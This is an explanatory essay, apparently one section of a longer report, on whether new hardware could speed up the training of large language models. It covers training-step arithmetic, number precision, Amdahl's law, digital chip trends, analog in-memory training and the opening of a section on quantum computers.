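The amount of data is another reason to expect little effect on general ability. Even if every action step in Nvidia's million hours taught a language model as much as a token of text, the collection would add only 0.3% to V4-Pro's training set. The images contain much more information, but developers already have far more video. Robot data also link actions to their results, but this would improve general ability much only if a model learned something from that link that it couldn't learn from text, video or simulation.

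PaLM-E is weak evidence that robot data can't improve a model's general ability, because its robot dataset was tiny by today's standards. A better test would train two large models that differ only in that one also gets a million hours of varied physical data, then compare them on questions unrelated to robots. Until someone reports a gain on such a test, the hundredfold growth in robot data is a reason to expect better robots sooner, but not a jump in general ability.

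## What hardware must do to train a large model

A new kind of chip could cause a step-change in computing power only if it did a large share of the work of training, did it accurately enough, and beat the digital chips on sale when factories could mass-produce it. A device that does one operation a thousand times faster may still meet none of these conditions.

### One training step

Most of a language model's parameters sit in grids of numbers called weight matrices, one or more for each layer of the network. A training step takes a batch of text and does four things with each matrix W. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Analog Training Scale*, write the first three like this:

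forward pass: y = W × x

backward pass: Wᵀ × δ

weight gradient: G = average of δ × xᵀ over the batch

Here x is the list of numbers that represents one token as it enters the layer, and y is the list that leaves it. After the last layer, the program compares the model's prediction with the actual token. This produces an error signal, δ, which measures how much the loss would change if each output changed slightly. The backward pass sends this signal to the previous layer, using the same weights with rows and columns swapped. The weight gradient, G, measures how each weight affected the error. The weight update changes W by a small multiple of G, in the direction that reduces the loss.

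A layer with a single weight of 2 and an input of 3 outputs 6 in the forward pass. If the error signal is 0.5, the backward pass sends back 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the weight gradient is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Subtracting 0.01 times this gradient lowers the weight from 2 to 1.985.

The precision column in the table follows the recipe in Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), which uses 4-bit numbers wherever possible.

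| Operation | Arithmetic per weight | Precision | Memory and data movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2 FLOP per token | 4-bit inputs | Reads the weights, saves every x |
| Backward pass | 2 FLOP per token | 4-bit inputs | Reads the weights again |
| Weight gradient | 2 FLOP per token | 4-bit inputs, 32-bit totals | Reads every saved x, combines results from many chips |
| Weight update | About 10 FLOP per step | 32-bit | Rewrites every weight |

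The first three operations account for the 6 in the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D. The update takes very little computation by comparison because it happens only once per batch, which can contain millions of tokens.

Some parts of training need more precision than others. A 4-bit number in Nvidia's format has 15 possible values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Each group of 16 neighbouring numbers shares a more precise scale factor, which scales the values to fit the group. This is precise enough for the inputs to a matrix multiplication, because each output adds up thousands of products and many of the rounding errors cancel. Nvidia also rounds gradients up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the errors average out. For example, 2.2 becomes 3 one time in five and 2 otherwise.

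The weight gradient is more sensitive to error because it adds up contributions from different examples, which can nearly cancel. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues give the example of two contributions, +10.0 and −9.9. Their sum is 0.1, so a 1% error in the first number is as large as the sum itself. They trained a small model on Shakespeare and found that storing the weights or the layers' outputs in 8 bits instead of 16 hardly affected the final loss, but storing the gradients in 8 bits ruined training. Nvidia's success with 4-bit inputs is consistent with this, since its recipe adds several corrections and keeps the gradients themselves in 32 bits.

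Updates need precision because they are tiny. In the usual 16-bit format for training, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged, even if the addition is repeated a thousand times. Developers therefore keep a 32-bit master copy of every weight. New hardware must either make equally small changes or keep a separate record of the changes it hasn't made yet. It must also withstand repeated rewriting, since a long run has many thousands of steps (VaultGemma's had 100,000) and each one changes every weight.

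Training stores four numbers for each weight: its master copy, its gradient and the two running averages that the most common update method keeps. Each takes up 4 bytes, for a total of 16 bytes per weight. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, would need about 26 terabytes for these numbers alone. That is more than the memory of a rack of 72 Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest. The saved inputs take up additional space. Large runs also train many copies of the model on different text and must combine the copies' gradients before each update. For a model with 12 billion parameters, each copy contributes 48 gigabytes of gradients per step.

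### Why running a model is easier

Running a finished model requires only the forward pass, so a chip can write the weights once and never change them. It doesn't have to save inputs for a backward pass or exchange gradients. In 4-bit form, V4-Pro's weights would take up about 0.9 terabytes, which fits on four Rubin chips.

Fixed weights also make errors easier to correct, because engineers can measure how a particular chip distorts a particular model and compensate for it. During training, the weights and signals keep changing, so a correction that works at the start may not work later. Errors also feed into the next update and can build up over thousands of steps. A chip that runs a model well may therefore be useless for training it, which is the main difficulty with analog hardware.

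Running a model takes more memory traffic per operation than training it. Epoch AI notes that arithmetic is typically the bottleneck in training, because a chip can fetch a weight from memory once and use it on thousands of tokens. When a model writes text, it produces one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the weights again for each one. By Nvidia's figures, a Rubin chip can do about 1,800 4-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. One byte holds two 4-bit weights, which are used in 4 operations for each answer in progress. The chip therefore has to write about 450 answers at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. With only one answer, they would be idle more than 99% of the time.

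### How much of reinforcement learning is running the model

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them. If training uses every attempt, writing takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and learning takes 6. Writing is therefore about a quarter of the arithmetic, but it takes a much larger share of the time.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating answers took 49% of the time per step on one workload and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% for a model with 7 billion parameters. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and the share passed 95% at 32,000 tokens or more. Some earlier systems that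 learned by trial and error were similar. Epoch AI notes that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go player, used most of its training compute to simulate games.

Chips spend much of this time waiting. *EfficientRollout* describes a step in which half the answers were ready within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds. In the usual setup, no update can begin until the last answer is finished. In a step that *History Rhymes* examines, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the writing phase. A chip that wrote a single long answer very quickly would therefore help more than one that wrote many answers at an ordinary speed.

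Software can remove some of the waiting by starting the next batch early, but the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly outdated version of itself. New hardware also has to improve on systems that use this method.

Hardware that could only run models might still speed up training if it met two conditions that don't apply in ordinary use. It would have to load new weights every step or every few steps, because each update changes them. The probabilities it computes would also have to match those computed by the chips that do the learning. Gholipour and colleagues warn that even small differences between the two can distort the updates, which is a serious concern for any chip whose arithmetic is approximate.

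### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up:

S = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part gets. Suppose a reinforcement learning run takes 100 hours, and 70 of those are spent writing attempts. If new chips do that part ten times faster, it takes 7 hours. The other 30 hours don't change, so the whole run takes 37 hours, which is 2.7 times faster. Even if the chips wrote the attempts instantly, the run would still take 30 hours.

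| Share of time spent writing attempts | Overall speed-up if writing is 10 times faster | Limit with infinitely fast writing |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 70% | 2.7× | 3.3× |
| 91% | 5.5× | 11× |

The gain is smaller if we count pretraining. If reinforcement learning takes half the total training time, and writing takes 70% of that half, then p is 35% and a chip that only runs models can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 1.54.

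The law also applies within a training step. If the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight gradient each take a third of the time, hardware that can't compute the weight gradient can at most triple the speed of pretraining.

### A moving target

Digital chips keep improving while analog and quantum hardware is in development. Rahman estimates in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit speed has grown 36% a year. Epoch AI reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) that the energy efficiency of the leading chips has improved at a similar rate.

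Performance per dollar has improved slightly faster. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips before Rubin. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful, which also works out at 49% a year over that longer period.

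This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so it doesn't change when a chip doubles its speed by halving the bits. Shorter numbers have brought large additional gains. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, does about 1 petaFLOP (10¹⁵ operations) a second with 16-bit numbers. Rubin does 4 with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 with 8-bit numbers and 35 with 4-bit numbers. Moving from 16 bits on the H100 to 4 bits on Rubin therefore gives a 35-fold increase in four years, but only a fourfold increase came without changing the format. The H100 could already run 8-bit numbers at double speed, so a developer who moves from those to 4-bit numbers on Rubin gains about 18-fold.

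To test whether 4-bit training works as well as 8-bit, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in 4 bits and compared it with one trained in 8 bits. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. On coding tests they averaged 56.7% and 59.5%, a gap that Nvidia suspects is noise. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end.

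By the refitted scaling law, removing 40% of the parameters from a model of this size, and so 40% of its training compute, would raise its loss about as much as 4-bit training does. If 4-bit arithmetic runs two or three times as fast as 8-bit, the gain would then equal only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much compute. The benchmark scores suggest that 4-bit training does less harm than this, and Nvidia found that returning to 16 bits near the end of training narrows the gap in loss. Training failed when all the main layers used 4 bits. Nvidia cautiously kept 16% of them in 16 bits, though training stayed stable with fewer. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) warns that its results, from medium-sized models, may not hold for larger production runs or for post-training.

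Shorter numbers can't provide gains like this for much longer. Only two more halvings separate 4 bits from 1.

The latest chips set a high standard. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt site could hold 40,000 Rubin chips and do 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the site would take about 83 days to finish a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the size that the fivefold trend implies for November 2026. At full speed, it would use about 0.07 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, including the power for everything besides the chips. An H100 on its own uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation. If a new device is no more precise than 4 bits, the lower figure is the right comparison for any claim that it saves energy.

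Memory used to improve more slowly than arithmetic. An older study by Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth doubled only every four years. That has also changed. Rubin's memory moves 19.2 terabytes a second, almost six times as much as the H100's.

Google now makes separate chips for training and for running models. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat describes the TPU 8t, designed for training, and the TPU 8i, which has more memory bandwidth for running models. Either chip can do both jobs, and each delivers up to twice the performance per watt of the previous generation. According to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A new chip that can only run models would enter the part of the market where digital chips are improving fastest.

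### From first chip to large fleet

The TPU, or Tensor Processing Unit, shows how long a new kind of accelerator can take to become important. Google built the first version in about 15 months and began using it in its data centres in 2015. That version could run models but not train them. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017) described it publicly, and by then Google had a second version that could do both. Outside customers could rent TPUs from 2018. By the end of 2025, Google owned more AI computing power than any other company, mostly in TPUs, and in the third quarter of 2026 its partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs.

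Google took about a decade to get from the first working chips to the largest fleet. Demand for AI was much smaller for most of that time, so a developer today might move faster. But Google had advantages that most inventors lack. It was its own first customer, it wrote its own software, and the TPU used ordinary digital circuits that existing factories could make.

An improved version of an established chip spreads much faster. Nvidia sold about 6,100 H100s in the third quarter of 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate. Two years later, customers were buying around 800,000 H100s and similar H200s a quarter, for $23 billion. Blackwell chips then overtook them within about two quarters of their first large sales, and by the end of 2025 hardly anyone was buying H100s. Customers could switch quickly because their existing software worked on the new chips.

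Designing the chips takes longer than it appears from the sales figures. Vahdat says Google anticipated the demand behind its two-chip design several years before announcing the chips in April 2026. Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i in the quarter it reported in September 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

These delays reduce the value of a laboratory result. Suppose a new chip offers ten times the performance per dollar of today's digital chips but takes five years to reach mass production. If digital chips keep improving by 49% a year, they will be 7.3 times better by then, and the new chip will be only about 1.4 times better than them unless its designers have improved it too. A hundredfold advantage would shrink to less than twofold after a decade.

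Sales volume matters just as much. If a chip with ten times the computing power per dollar took 1% of the world's spending on AI chips, it would add only about 9% to the computing power sold that year. It would need about 11% of spending to double the total.

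## Analog hardware: can it train large models?

Analog in-memory computing does matrix-vector multiplication with currents and voltages, inside the memory that holds the weights. It could take over the forward and backward passes of training, which make up about two thirds of the arithmetic. Computing the weight gradient still seems to need digital chips, though, and most of the evidence comes from simulations. *Making Analog Training Scale*, by Wu and colleagues, lists earlier attempts to train networks this way. The largest network with all its weights on physical analog hardware had about 205,000 weights, roughly eight million times fewer than DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

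### How a grid of cells multiplies

The memory is a grid of wires with a tiny device, called a cell, at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it. To multiply the weights by a list of inputs, the chip applies each input as a voltage to one column of the grid. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage. By Kirchhoff's law, the currents that flow into the same row wire add up. The total current from row i is therefore

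I_i = G_i1 × V_1 + G_i2 × V_2 + …

where G is a conductance and V is a voltage. That is one entry of the matrix-vector product.

If a row has two cells with conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens, and the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts, the cells pass 0.6 and 0.5 microamps, and the row carries 1.1 microamps in total. A conductance can't be negative, so each weight also has a reference cell, whose current the chip subtracts. If both reference cells are at 4 microsiemens, the two weights are effectively −1 and +1. The reference current is 1.2 microamps, so the result is −0.1 microamps.

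All the cells multiply at once, so a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells does a million multiplications in a single step. For the backward pass, the chip applies the error signal to the rows and reads the columns, which multiplies the signal by the transposed weight matrix without moving any weights.

Analog hardware saves energy by leaving the weights in place. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States*, estimate that reading one byte from a small digital memory takes about 1 picojoule. That is 14 times the energy a site full of Nvidia's Rubin chips would use per 4-bit operation. But digital chips reuse each fetched weight many times during training, so analog hardware can save less energy in training than when a model is writing a single answer.

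Li and colleagues cite analog chips that do 30 trillion and more than 210 trillion operations per joule, and put commercial digital chips at around 10 trillion. The Rubin site would do about 14 trillion per joule with 4-bit numbers, including the power for cooling and networking. The analog chips are therefore about 2 to 15 times as efficient as the Rubin site, but this overstates their advantage because it compares experimental chips alone with a complete data centre.

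### What goes wrong in training

The rest of the computer is digital, so one converter has to turn each input into a voltage and another has to turn each output current back into a number. Each converter has a fixed range and a limited number of levels, so signals that are too large get cut off and signals that are too small are lost. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, note that the power and area of analog circuits grow exponentially with their precision. In a small test by Wu and colleagues, cutting the output converters from 8 bits to 4 raised the loss from 2.33 to 3.53. Reducing the precision of the input converters had much less effect.

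Bigger grids do more multiplications per conversion. A 1,000-by-1,000 grid does 500, while a 64-by-64 grid does 32. But a longer row adds up more currents, so its total varies more and is harder to fit within the converter's range. When a total falls outside that range, the chip can halve the inputs and try again, which takes another read.

The cells are noisy. Their conductances fluctuate between reads, drift over time, and rarely match their target values exactly.

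Changing the weights is harder than reading them. In principle, the grid can compute the weight gradient and update every weight in a single operation. The chip turns each input and each error signal into a random series of voltage pulses, and a cell changes only when pulses arrive on its row and column at the same time. If the column has a pulse in 30% of time slots and the row in 20%, they coincide in 6%, so the average change is proportional to the product of the two signals.

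This works well only if an up pulse and a down pulse cancel out, which they usually don't. Gokmen and Haensch (2019), in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, showed that a real cell follows this rule:

w ← w − ηΔw × F(w) − η|Δw| × G(w)

Here Δw is the gradient, η sets the size of each step, F is the cell's average response to up and down pulses, and G is half the difference between them. An ideal cell has F = 1 and G = 0. In one of their examples, F is 1 and G is 1.66w. At a weight of 0.3, G is about 0.5, so the weight moves half as far up as it should and one and a half times as far down. Successive gradients often point in opposite directions, and each pair of opposite updates leaves this weight slightly lower. This acts like weight decay that can't be turned off, and it gets stronger as the updates get larger.

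Many cells also change in steps too coarse for training. Resistive memory, or ReRAM, stores a weight in a filament of atoms and usually offers about 16 levels. Li and colleagues say that good training typically needs at least 256 levels, and in their test training failed with 20 or fewer. Electrochemical memory, or ECRAM, can have thousands of levels but is harder to make. It needs a third terminal, uses unstable materials and doesn't fit easily into standard chip manufacturing.

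Finally, cells wear out. IBM Research's *New algorithms open possibilities for training AI models on analog chips* explains that training can change weights billions or trillions of times, which degrades the material. A large run would take trillions of writes if the chip updated its cells after every token, but might take only 100,000 if it updated them once per batch.

### Tiki-Taka and mixed precision

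One family of remedies keeps the updates inside the grid. Gokmen and Haensch named their method Tiki-Taka, after the short passes of Spain's football team. It splits each weight matrix into two:

W = γA + C

The number γ sets how much A contributes. The gradient pulses go to A. Its reference cells are set so that A reads zero at the point where up and down pulses have equal effects. Random up and down pulses then push A back towards zero, while a consistent gradient pushes it away. The chip regularly reads A and transfers what A has accumulated to C, which changes more slowly. In simulations of three kinds of small network, Tiki-Taka with uneven cells did as well as ordinary training with ideal cells.

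Setting the reference cells takes an extra step before training. The chip sends every cell alternating up and down pulses until its conductance settles at the point where the pulses balance, then copies that value to the reference cell. This balance point can drift, so IBM Research developed two later versions, c-TTv2 and AGAD, that tolerate drift and noise better. Both made far fewer errors in simulations than the version before them. Larger networks still performed worse than they should have, and Tayfun Gokmen, who leads the work, said the team still doesn't understand why.

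Li and colleagues deal with coarse writes by using several grids for each weight, much as a number uses several digits. They train the first grid to store a rough value and each later grid to store a finer correction. If the second grid counted for a sixteenth as much as the first, two 16-level grids could represent about 256 values. In simulated image-recognition tests, their method beat others that train inside the grid.

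In mixed-precision training, which S. R. Nandakumar and colleagues demonstrated in 2020, the grid does the forward and backward passes, while a digital processor computes the weight gradients and stores the updates until they are big enough to write. Suppose the smallest change a cell can make is 0.002 and each update is 0.0003. After seven updates, the stored total is 0.0021, so the processor sends one pulse and keeps the remaining 0.0001 for later. Writing less often also reduces wear on the chip. Li and colleagues object that the method needs a lot of digital memory and computation, which is part of what analog hardware was supposed to avoid.

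### The largest simulated training run

Wu and colleagues took the mixed-precision approach much further in simulations published in September 2026. They kept the weight gradients digital because rounding errors affect them badly. They also found that splitting the update for one batch into many small writes made it less accurate, since each write adds its own error.

They trained Transformers of five sizes, from 6.8 million to 123.6 million parameters, on about 20 tokens of public web text per parameter. They trained each size once with ordinary digital arithmetic and once with simulated grids of lithium ECRAM. The simulation used measurements of real cells to model their coarse steps, uneven responses and noise. It also included 16-bit input and 9-bit output converters.

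Two design choices made a big difference. Wide layers need small weights, which would normally use only a few of each cell's levels. Wu and colleagues therefore spread the stored values across most of the cell's range and converted them back with a digital scale factor. They also rescaled the signals so that they fitted the converters. Without these changes, the older mixed-precision method reached a loss of 10.83 on the 30-million-parameter model. Guessing at random among the 50,257 possible tokens gives 10.82, so that model had learned nothing. The full method did far better:

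| Parameters | Analog loss | Digital loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 million | 6.61 | 6.35 | 0.26 |
| 16.0 million | 5.62 | 5.30 | 0.32 |
| 29.9 million | 4.87 | 4.55 | 0.32 |

The gap persisted at all five sizes, but the losses fell at nearly the same rate as the models grew. Wu and colleagues fitted these curves:

analog: L ∝ N^−0.231

digital: L ∝ N^−0.238

Using ten times the parameters and ten times the text would cut the loss by 41% in the analog case and 42% in the digital one.

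At 30 million parameters, the analog model's loss was 7% higher than the digital model's. According to the digital curve, a digital model with a quarter fewer parameters could match that loss using 57% of the compute. Analog training would therefore need about 1.8 times as many operations to produce an equally good model.

These curves can't predict what would happen at the frontier. Extended to a trillion parameters, the digital curve gives a loss of about 0.4, which is below the minimum of about 1.8 that the refitted Chinchilla law gives for any model. Wu and colleagues left that minimum out of their fits, which they call preliminary, and ran each condition only once. The similar slopes are good evidence that the simulated flaws don't suddenly ruin training below 124 million parameters, but little evidence about models ten thousand times larger.

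Tests of specific skills are also inconclusive. The largest analog model averaged 37.6% on ten reasoning tests, compared with 39.0% for its digital counterpart. But the smallest analog model beat the smallest digital one, so the models were probably too weak for these scores to mean much.

Smaller experiments on Shakespeare's text suggest that most of the remaining gap comes from getting signals into and out of the grid, which is also where extra precision takes the most resources. An eight-layer analog model reached a loss of 1.89, compared with 1.84 for the digital model. With perfect converters and noiseless reads, the analog model reached 1.85. Wu and colleagues didn't model the energy, area or delay of their converters, and they say they haven't shown any saving over digital hardware.

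The type of cell mattered even more. In a closely related version of the test, lithium ECRAM, the hardest kind of cell to manufacture, did best at 1.86, followed by a standard ReRAM array at 2.27 and phase-change memory at 2.79. Phase-change memory stores weights in a special glass, and IBM and others have already built chips with it.

### Why the gain stops near threefold

If the weight gradient is still computed digitally, a third of the arithmetic stays digital, and Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of three. If analog grids were ten times faster than digital chips, the whole training step would be 2.5 times faster.

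A developer with a fixed number of digital chips could train with at most three times as much compute, however many analog chips it bought, because the digital chips would still have to do a third of the work.

The actual limit is lower because Wu and colleagues also left attention digital. Attention is the part of a Transformer that compares each token with earlier ones, and these comparisons account for about 13% of the arithmetic in their largest model. Counting this digital work lowers the limit to about 2.4. If analog training also needs 1.8 times as many operations to reach the same loss, the gain shrinks to perhaps a third more effective compute.

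Reinforcement learning looks slightly better suited to analog hardware. Generating the model's attempts adds another forward pass, so the weight gradient makes up only a quarter of the arithmetic, and the maximum speedup rises to fourfold. But the frequent weight changes would wear out the analog cells, and noise would keep the analog chip's probabilities from exactly matching those computed on the digital chips.

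The main attraction of methods that compute gradients inside the grid is that they could avoid the limit. But the largest model that Wu and colleagues list for the Tiki-Taka family had 27 million weights. The training was also simulated, and it only adapted a model that had already learned to recognise images on digital hardware. To gain more than threefold, developers would have to rely on the methods that have so far been hardest to scale.

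Even the largest simulated run, by Wu and colleagues, used only about 2.5 billion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training compute. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 270 million times as much. If analog training compute grew fivefold a year, it would take 12 years to reach that level. Analog developers could move faster because they already know how to train large models on digital chips, but they would have to build the hardware first.

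### Running finished models

Analog chips are much closer to being useful for running trained models than for training them. The weights stay fixed, so uneven pulses and wear hardly matter, and engineers can prepare the model for the noise.

Büchel and colleagues, most of them at IBM, did this with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has over 3 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They had each model write up to 20 billion tokens of text, then trained a copy to imitate the original on that text. They added random noise to the copy's weights at every forward pass during training, so the copy learned to give good answers even when its weights were slightly wrong. The process used less than 1% as many tokens as the original pretraining.

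With realistic noise, the adapted models were about as accurate as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. They also gained as much from extra compute at inference as the digital versions did. The noise was based on measurements of existing hardware, but the models ran in simulation. Earlier tests of this kind of adaptation on real analog chips used networks with fewer than 50 million parameters.

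Büchel and colleagues also cite an estimate that analog chips with stacked layers of memory could run mixture-of-experts models with as little as a thousandth of the energy GPUs use. These models suit the hardware because the memory holds its contents without power, so idle experts use very little energy. At two cells per weight, storing V4-Pro would take over 3 trillion cells, which is why the designs stack them in layers.

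Büchel and colleagues left attention digital. Attention suits this kind of memory poorly because a model generates each new token using stored information about the earlier ones, and that information changes too often for cells that are slow to write and wear out. Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024), in *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, designed a grid of gain cells for attention. These cells store values as electric charge, which is quick to write and doesn't wear them out.

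One grid compares the new token with the earlier ones. Its output goes to a second grid as pulses of varying length, which avoids the usual converters between the two. The second grid combines the stored information according to how relevant each earlier token is. Resistance in the wires weakens signals over long distances, so the team limited each grid to 64 by 64 cells and used 16 pairs to cover the last 1,024 tokens. After they adapted GPT-2's weights to the circuit, the model performed about as well as the original.

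In circuit simulations, the design computed attention up to 100 times faster than GPUs. The preprint claimed that it also used up to 100,000 times less energy, but the version published in 2025 lowered that figure to 10,000. Both energy figures are for attention alone, so the saving for the whole model would be much smaller.

The charge also leaks away. In the ordinary silicon version, it falls by nearly two thirds in 5 milliseconds. Unless something refreshed the cells, a model would have to write about 200,000 tokens a second to fit all 1,024 tokens into that time. Gain cells made from other materials can hold their charge for seconds, which would be long enough for a 1,024-token window. Current models can have windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens, which would require a much larger design.

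### Light, oscillators and noise

Electrical grids are one example of physical systems with adjustable parts that can learn to compute. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024), a review published in *Nature* in 2025, covers many others. Some imitate the operations of a digital network, as the grids do. In others, researchers let the system follow its natural physics and adjust it until the result is useful.

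Optical computers encode each input in the brightness or phase of a light beam, and adjustable components mix the beams to produce weighted sums. Light sent backward through the same components can do the backward pass, and combining it with a copy of the forward light can give the weight gradients. This method works properly only if the system loses very little light, or loses it evenly. Most versions also use digital electronics for the steps between layers. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) suggests that training on the device could compensate for differences between optical parts, but that doing it quickly will require better combinations of memory, electronics and optics.

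Many physical systems can't run backward in a useful way, so researchers often train them with a digital model of the hardware. In physics-aware training, the hardware does the forward pass and the digital model does the backward pass. Two thirds of the arithmetic is therefore still digital, which limits the speed-up to a factor of 1.5. Training entirely on the digital model and then setting the hardware to match saves no computation during training, and usually takes more than training an ordinary network.

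Another method is to nudge each weight and see whether the error falls, which needs no model of the hardware. But the number of nudges grows with the number of weights, so it would be far too slow for a trillion weights.

The table compares how much work the main approaches leave to digital chips.

| Approach | Digital work in training | Limit on speed-up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-aware training | Backward pass and weight gradient | 1.5× | 10,000 parameters |
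| Mixed precision | Weight gradient, usually attention | 3×, or about 2.4× with attention | 124 million parameters, simulated |
| Tiki-Taka family | Much less | No fixed limit | 27 million weights, simulated and pretrained digitally |
| Analog chips for finished models | All of it | No gain in pretraining | Over 3 billion parameters, simulated noise |

Equilibrium propagation is meant to use the hardware's physics for nearly all the computation. It suits systems that settle into a low-energy state, such as a group of oscillators whose connections pull their rhythms together. The input holds some parts of the system in place, and the output is the pattern the others settle into. A researcher then pushes the output slightly towards the right answer and lets the system settle again. Comparing the two states at each connection shows how to change it. Momeni and colleagues say that methods like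 this could train networks with 10,000 times less energy than GPUs. But the hardware has to store the first state while it produces the second, and some early demonstrations used external memory for that, which lost much of the energy saving.

Thermodynamic computers use the random noise that heat creates in circuits. Some AI models generate images by making many random choices, and digital chips spend energy producing the random numbers for them. Thermal noise could supply those numbers with almost no energy. In October 2025, the US start-up Extropic estimated from a model of the hardware that such chips could match GPUs on a simple test, generating tiny pictures of clothes, with about one ten-thousandth of the energy.

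Un-0, a simulation from another US start-up, Unconventional AI, is at a similar stage. The company's claim of a thousandfold energy saving can't be tested until it builds a chip. Such claims need to count the energy used by the converters, memory and digital processors around the physical part, which is often much of the system's total.

### How optimistic to be

Momeni and colleagues think physical hardware could eventually train models 1,000 times larger than those of 2024, given enough research. They argue that physical systems might keep scaling after digital ones become impractical, but accept that physical networks are currently far from competitive and that no method of training them has matched ordinary training at scale.

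The case for optimism is stronger than the small experiments suggest. Wu and colleagues changed how existing kinds of cell store weights and handle signals, and went from a method that learned nothing to one within 7% of the digital loss. Someone might find an equally simple way to compute gradients inside the grid. If so, and if complete systems reached the best efficiency Li and colleagues cite, they would do about 15 times as many operations per joule as a Rubin site.

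But digital chips have been getting about 40% more efficient each year, so they would close a fifteenfold gap in eight years. Analog chips could also take longer to spread than Google's TPU did, because their developers still need a reliable cell with hundreds of levels and a factory that can put billions of those cells on a chip.

A 2024 Epoch AI study found that energy made up only 2–6% of the cost of developing frontier models. An analog chip that used no electricity but cost as much per operation as a digital one would therefore barely reduce the price of a training run, and the savings wouldn't buy much more compute. It would help most where a developer has money for more chips but can't get the power to run them.

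The next useful evidence would be a language model of around 100 million parameters trained on a physical analog chip to nearly the loss digital hardware reaches, with the whole system's energy use measured. The model would still be very small, but training it would test the two biggest assumptions in the simulations, that real cells behave like the simulated ones and that the converters don't use up the energy saved.

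## Quantum computers: can they train large models?

Quantum computers could solve a few problems far faster than any known method on ordinary ("classical") computers. But no known quantum algorithm would train a large language model faster, after allowing for the time it takes to correct errors and load the data. In April 2026 a team from Caltech, Google and elsewhere found a way around part of the loading problem, but their method saves memory rather than time.

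### How a quantum computer works

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a superposition of the two, with a number called an amplitude for each. Measuring the qubit destroys the amplitudes and leaves a 0 or 1, with probabilities equal to the squares of the amplitudes. A qubit with amplitudes of 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1 has a 36% chance of giving 0 and a 64% chance of giving 1.

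Two qubits have four amplitudes, one for each of 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. Sixty qubits have about 10¹⁸, and a single operation can change all of them. Measuring such a state would return just one answer at random, so the common description of this as trying every answer at once is misleading. Because amplitudes can be negative, a good algorithm makes the contributions to wrong answers cancel out and the contributions to the right one add up. Researchers know how to do this for only some kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers.

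Qubits are also fragile. On good current machines, roughly one in a thousand two-qubit operations goes wrong, and a long calculation needs billions of these operations. Engineers can't make backup copies, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied. Instead, they spread the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly compare groups of these to find errors without revealing the information. In common designs, a logical qubit reliable enough for long calculations takes hundreds or thousands of physical qubits.

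### Slow steps and the break-even point

Error correction makes each step of a quantum computation slow. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, takes about 1.1 microseconds for one round of error checks, and a logical operation typically needs ten or more rounds. Even if a logical operation takes only 10 microseconds, one Nvidia Rubin chip can do 350 billion 4-bit operations in that time. A quantum computer can therefore be faster only if its algorithm needs vastly fewer steps.

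The most widely applicable speed-up is quadratic. Grover's algorithm, from 1996, finds one marked item among N in about √N steps. Suppose a task takes N steps of length t_c on a classical machine and √N steps of length t_q on a quantum one. The quantum computer is faster if √N × t_q is less than N × t_c, which means that

N > (t_q / t_c)²

If a quantum step takes a million times as long as a classical one, the task has to be more than a trillion steps long for the quantum computer to finish first.

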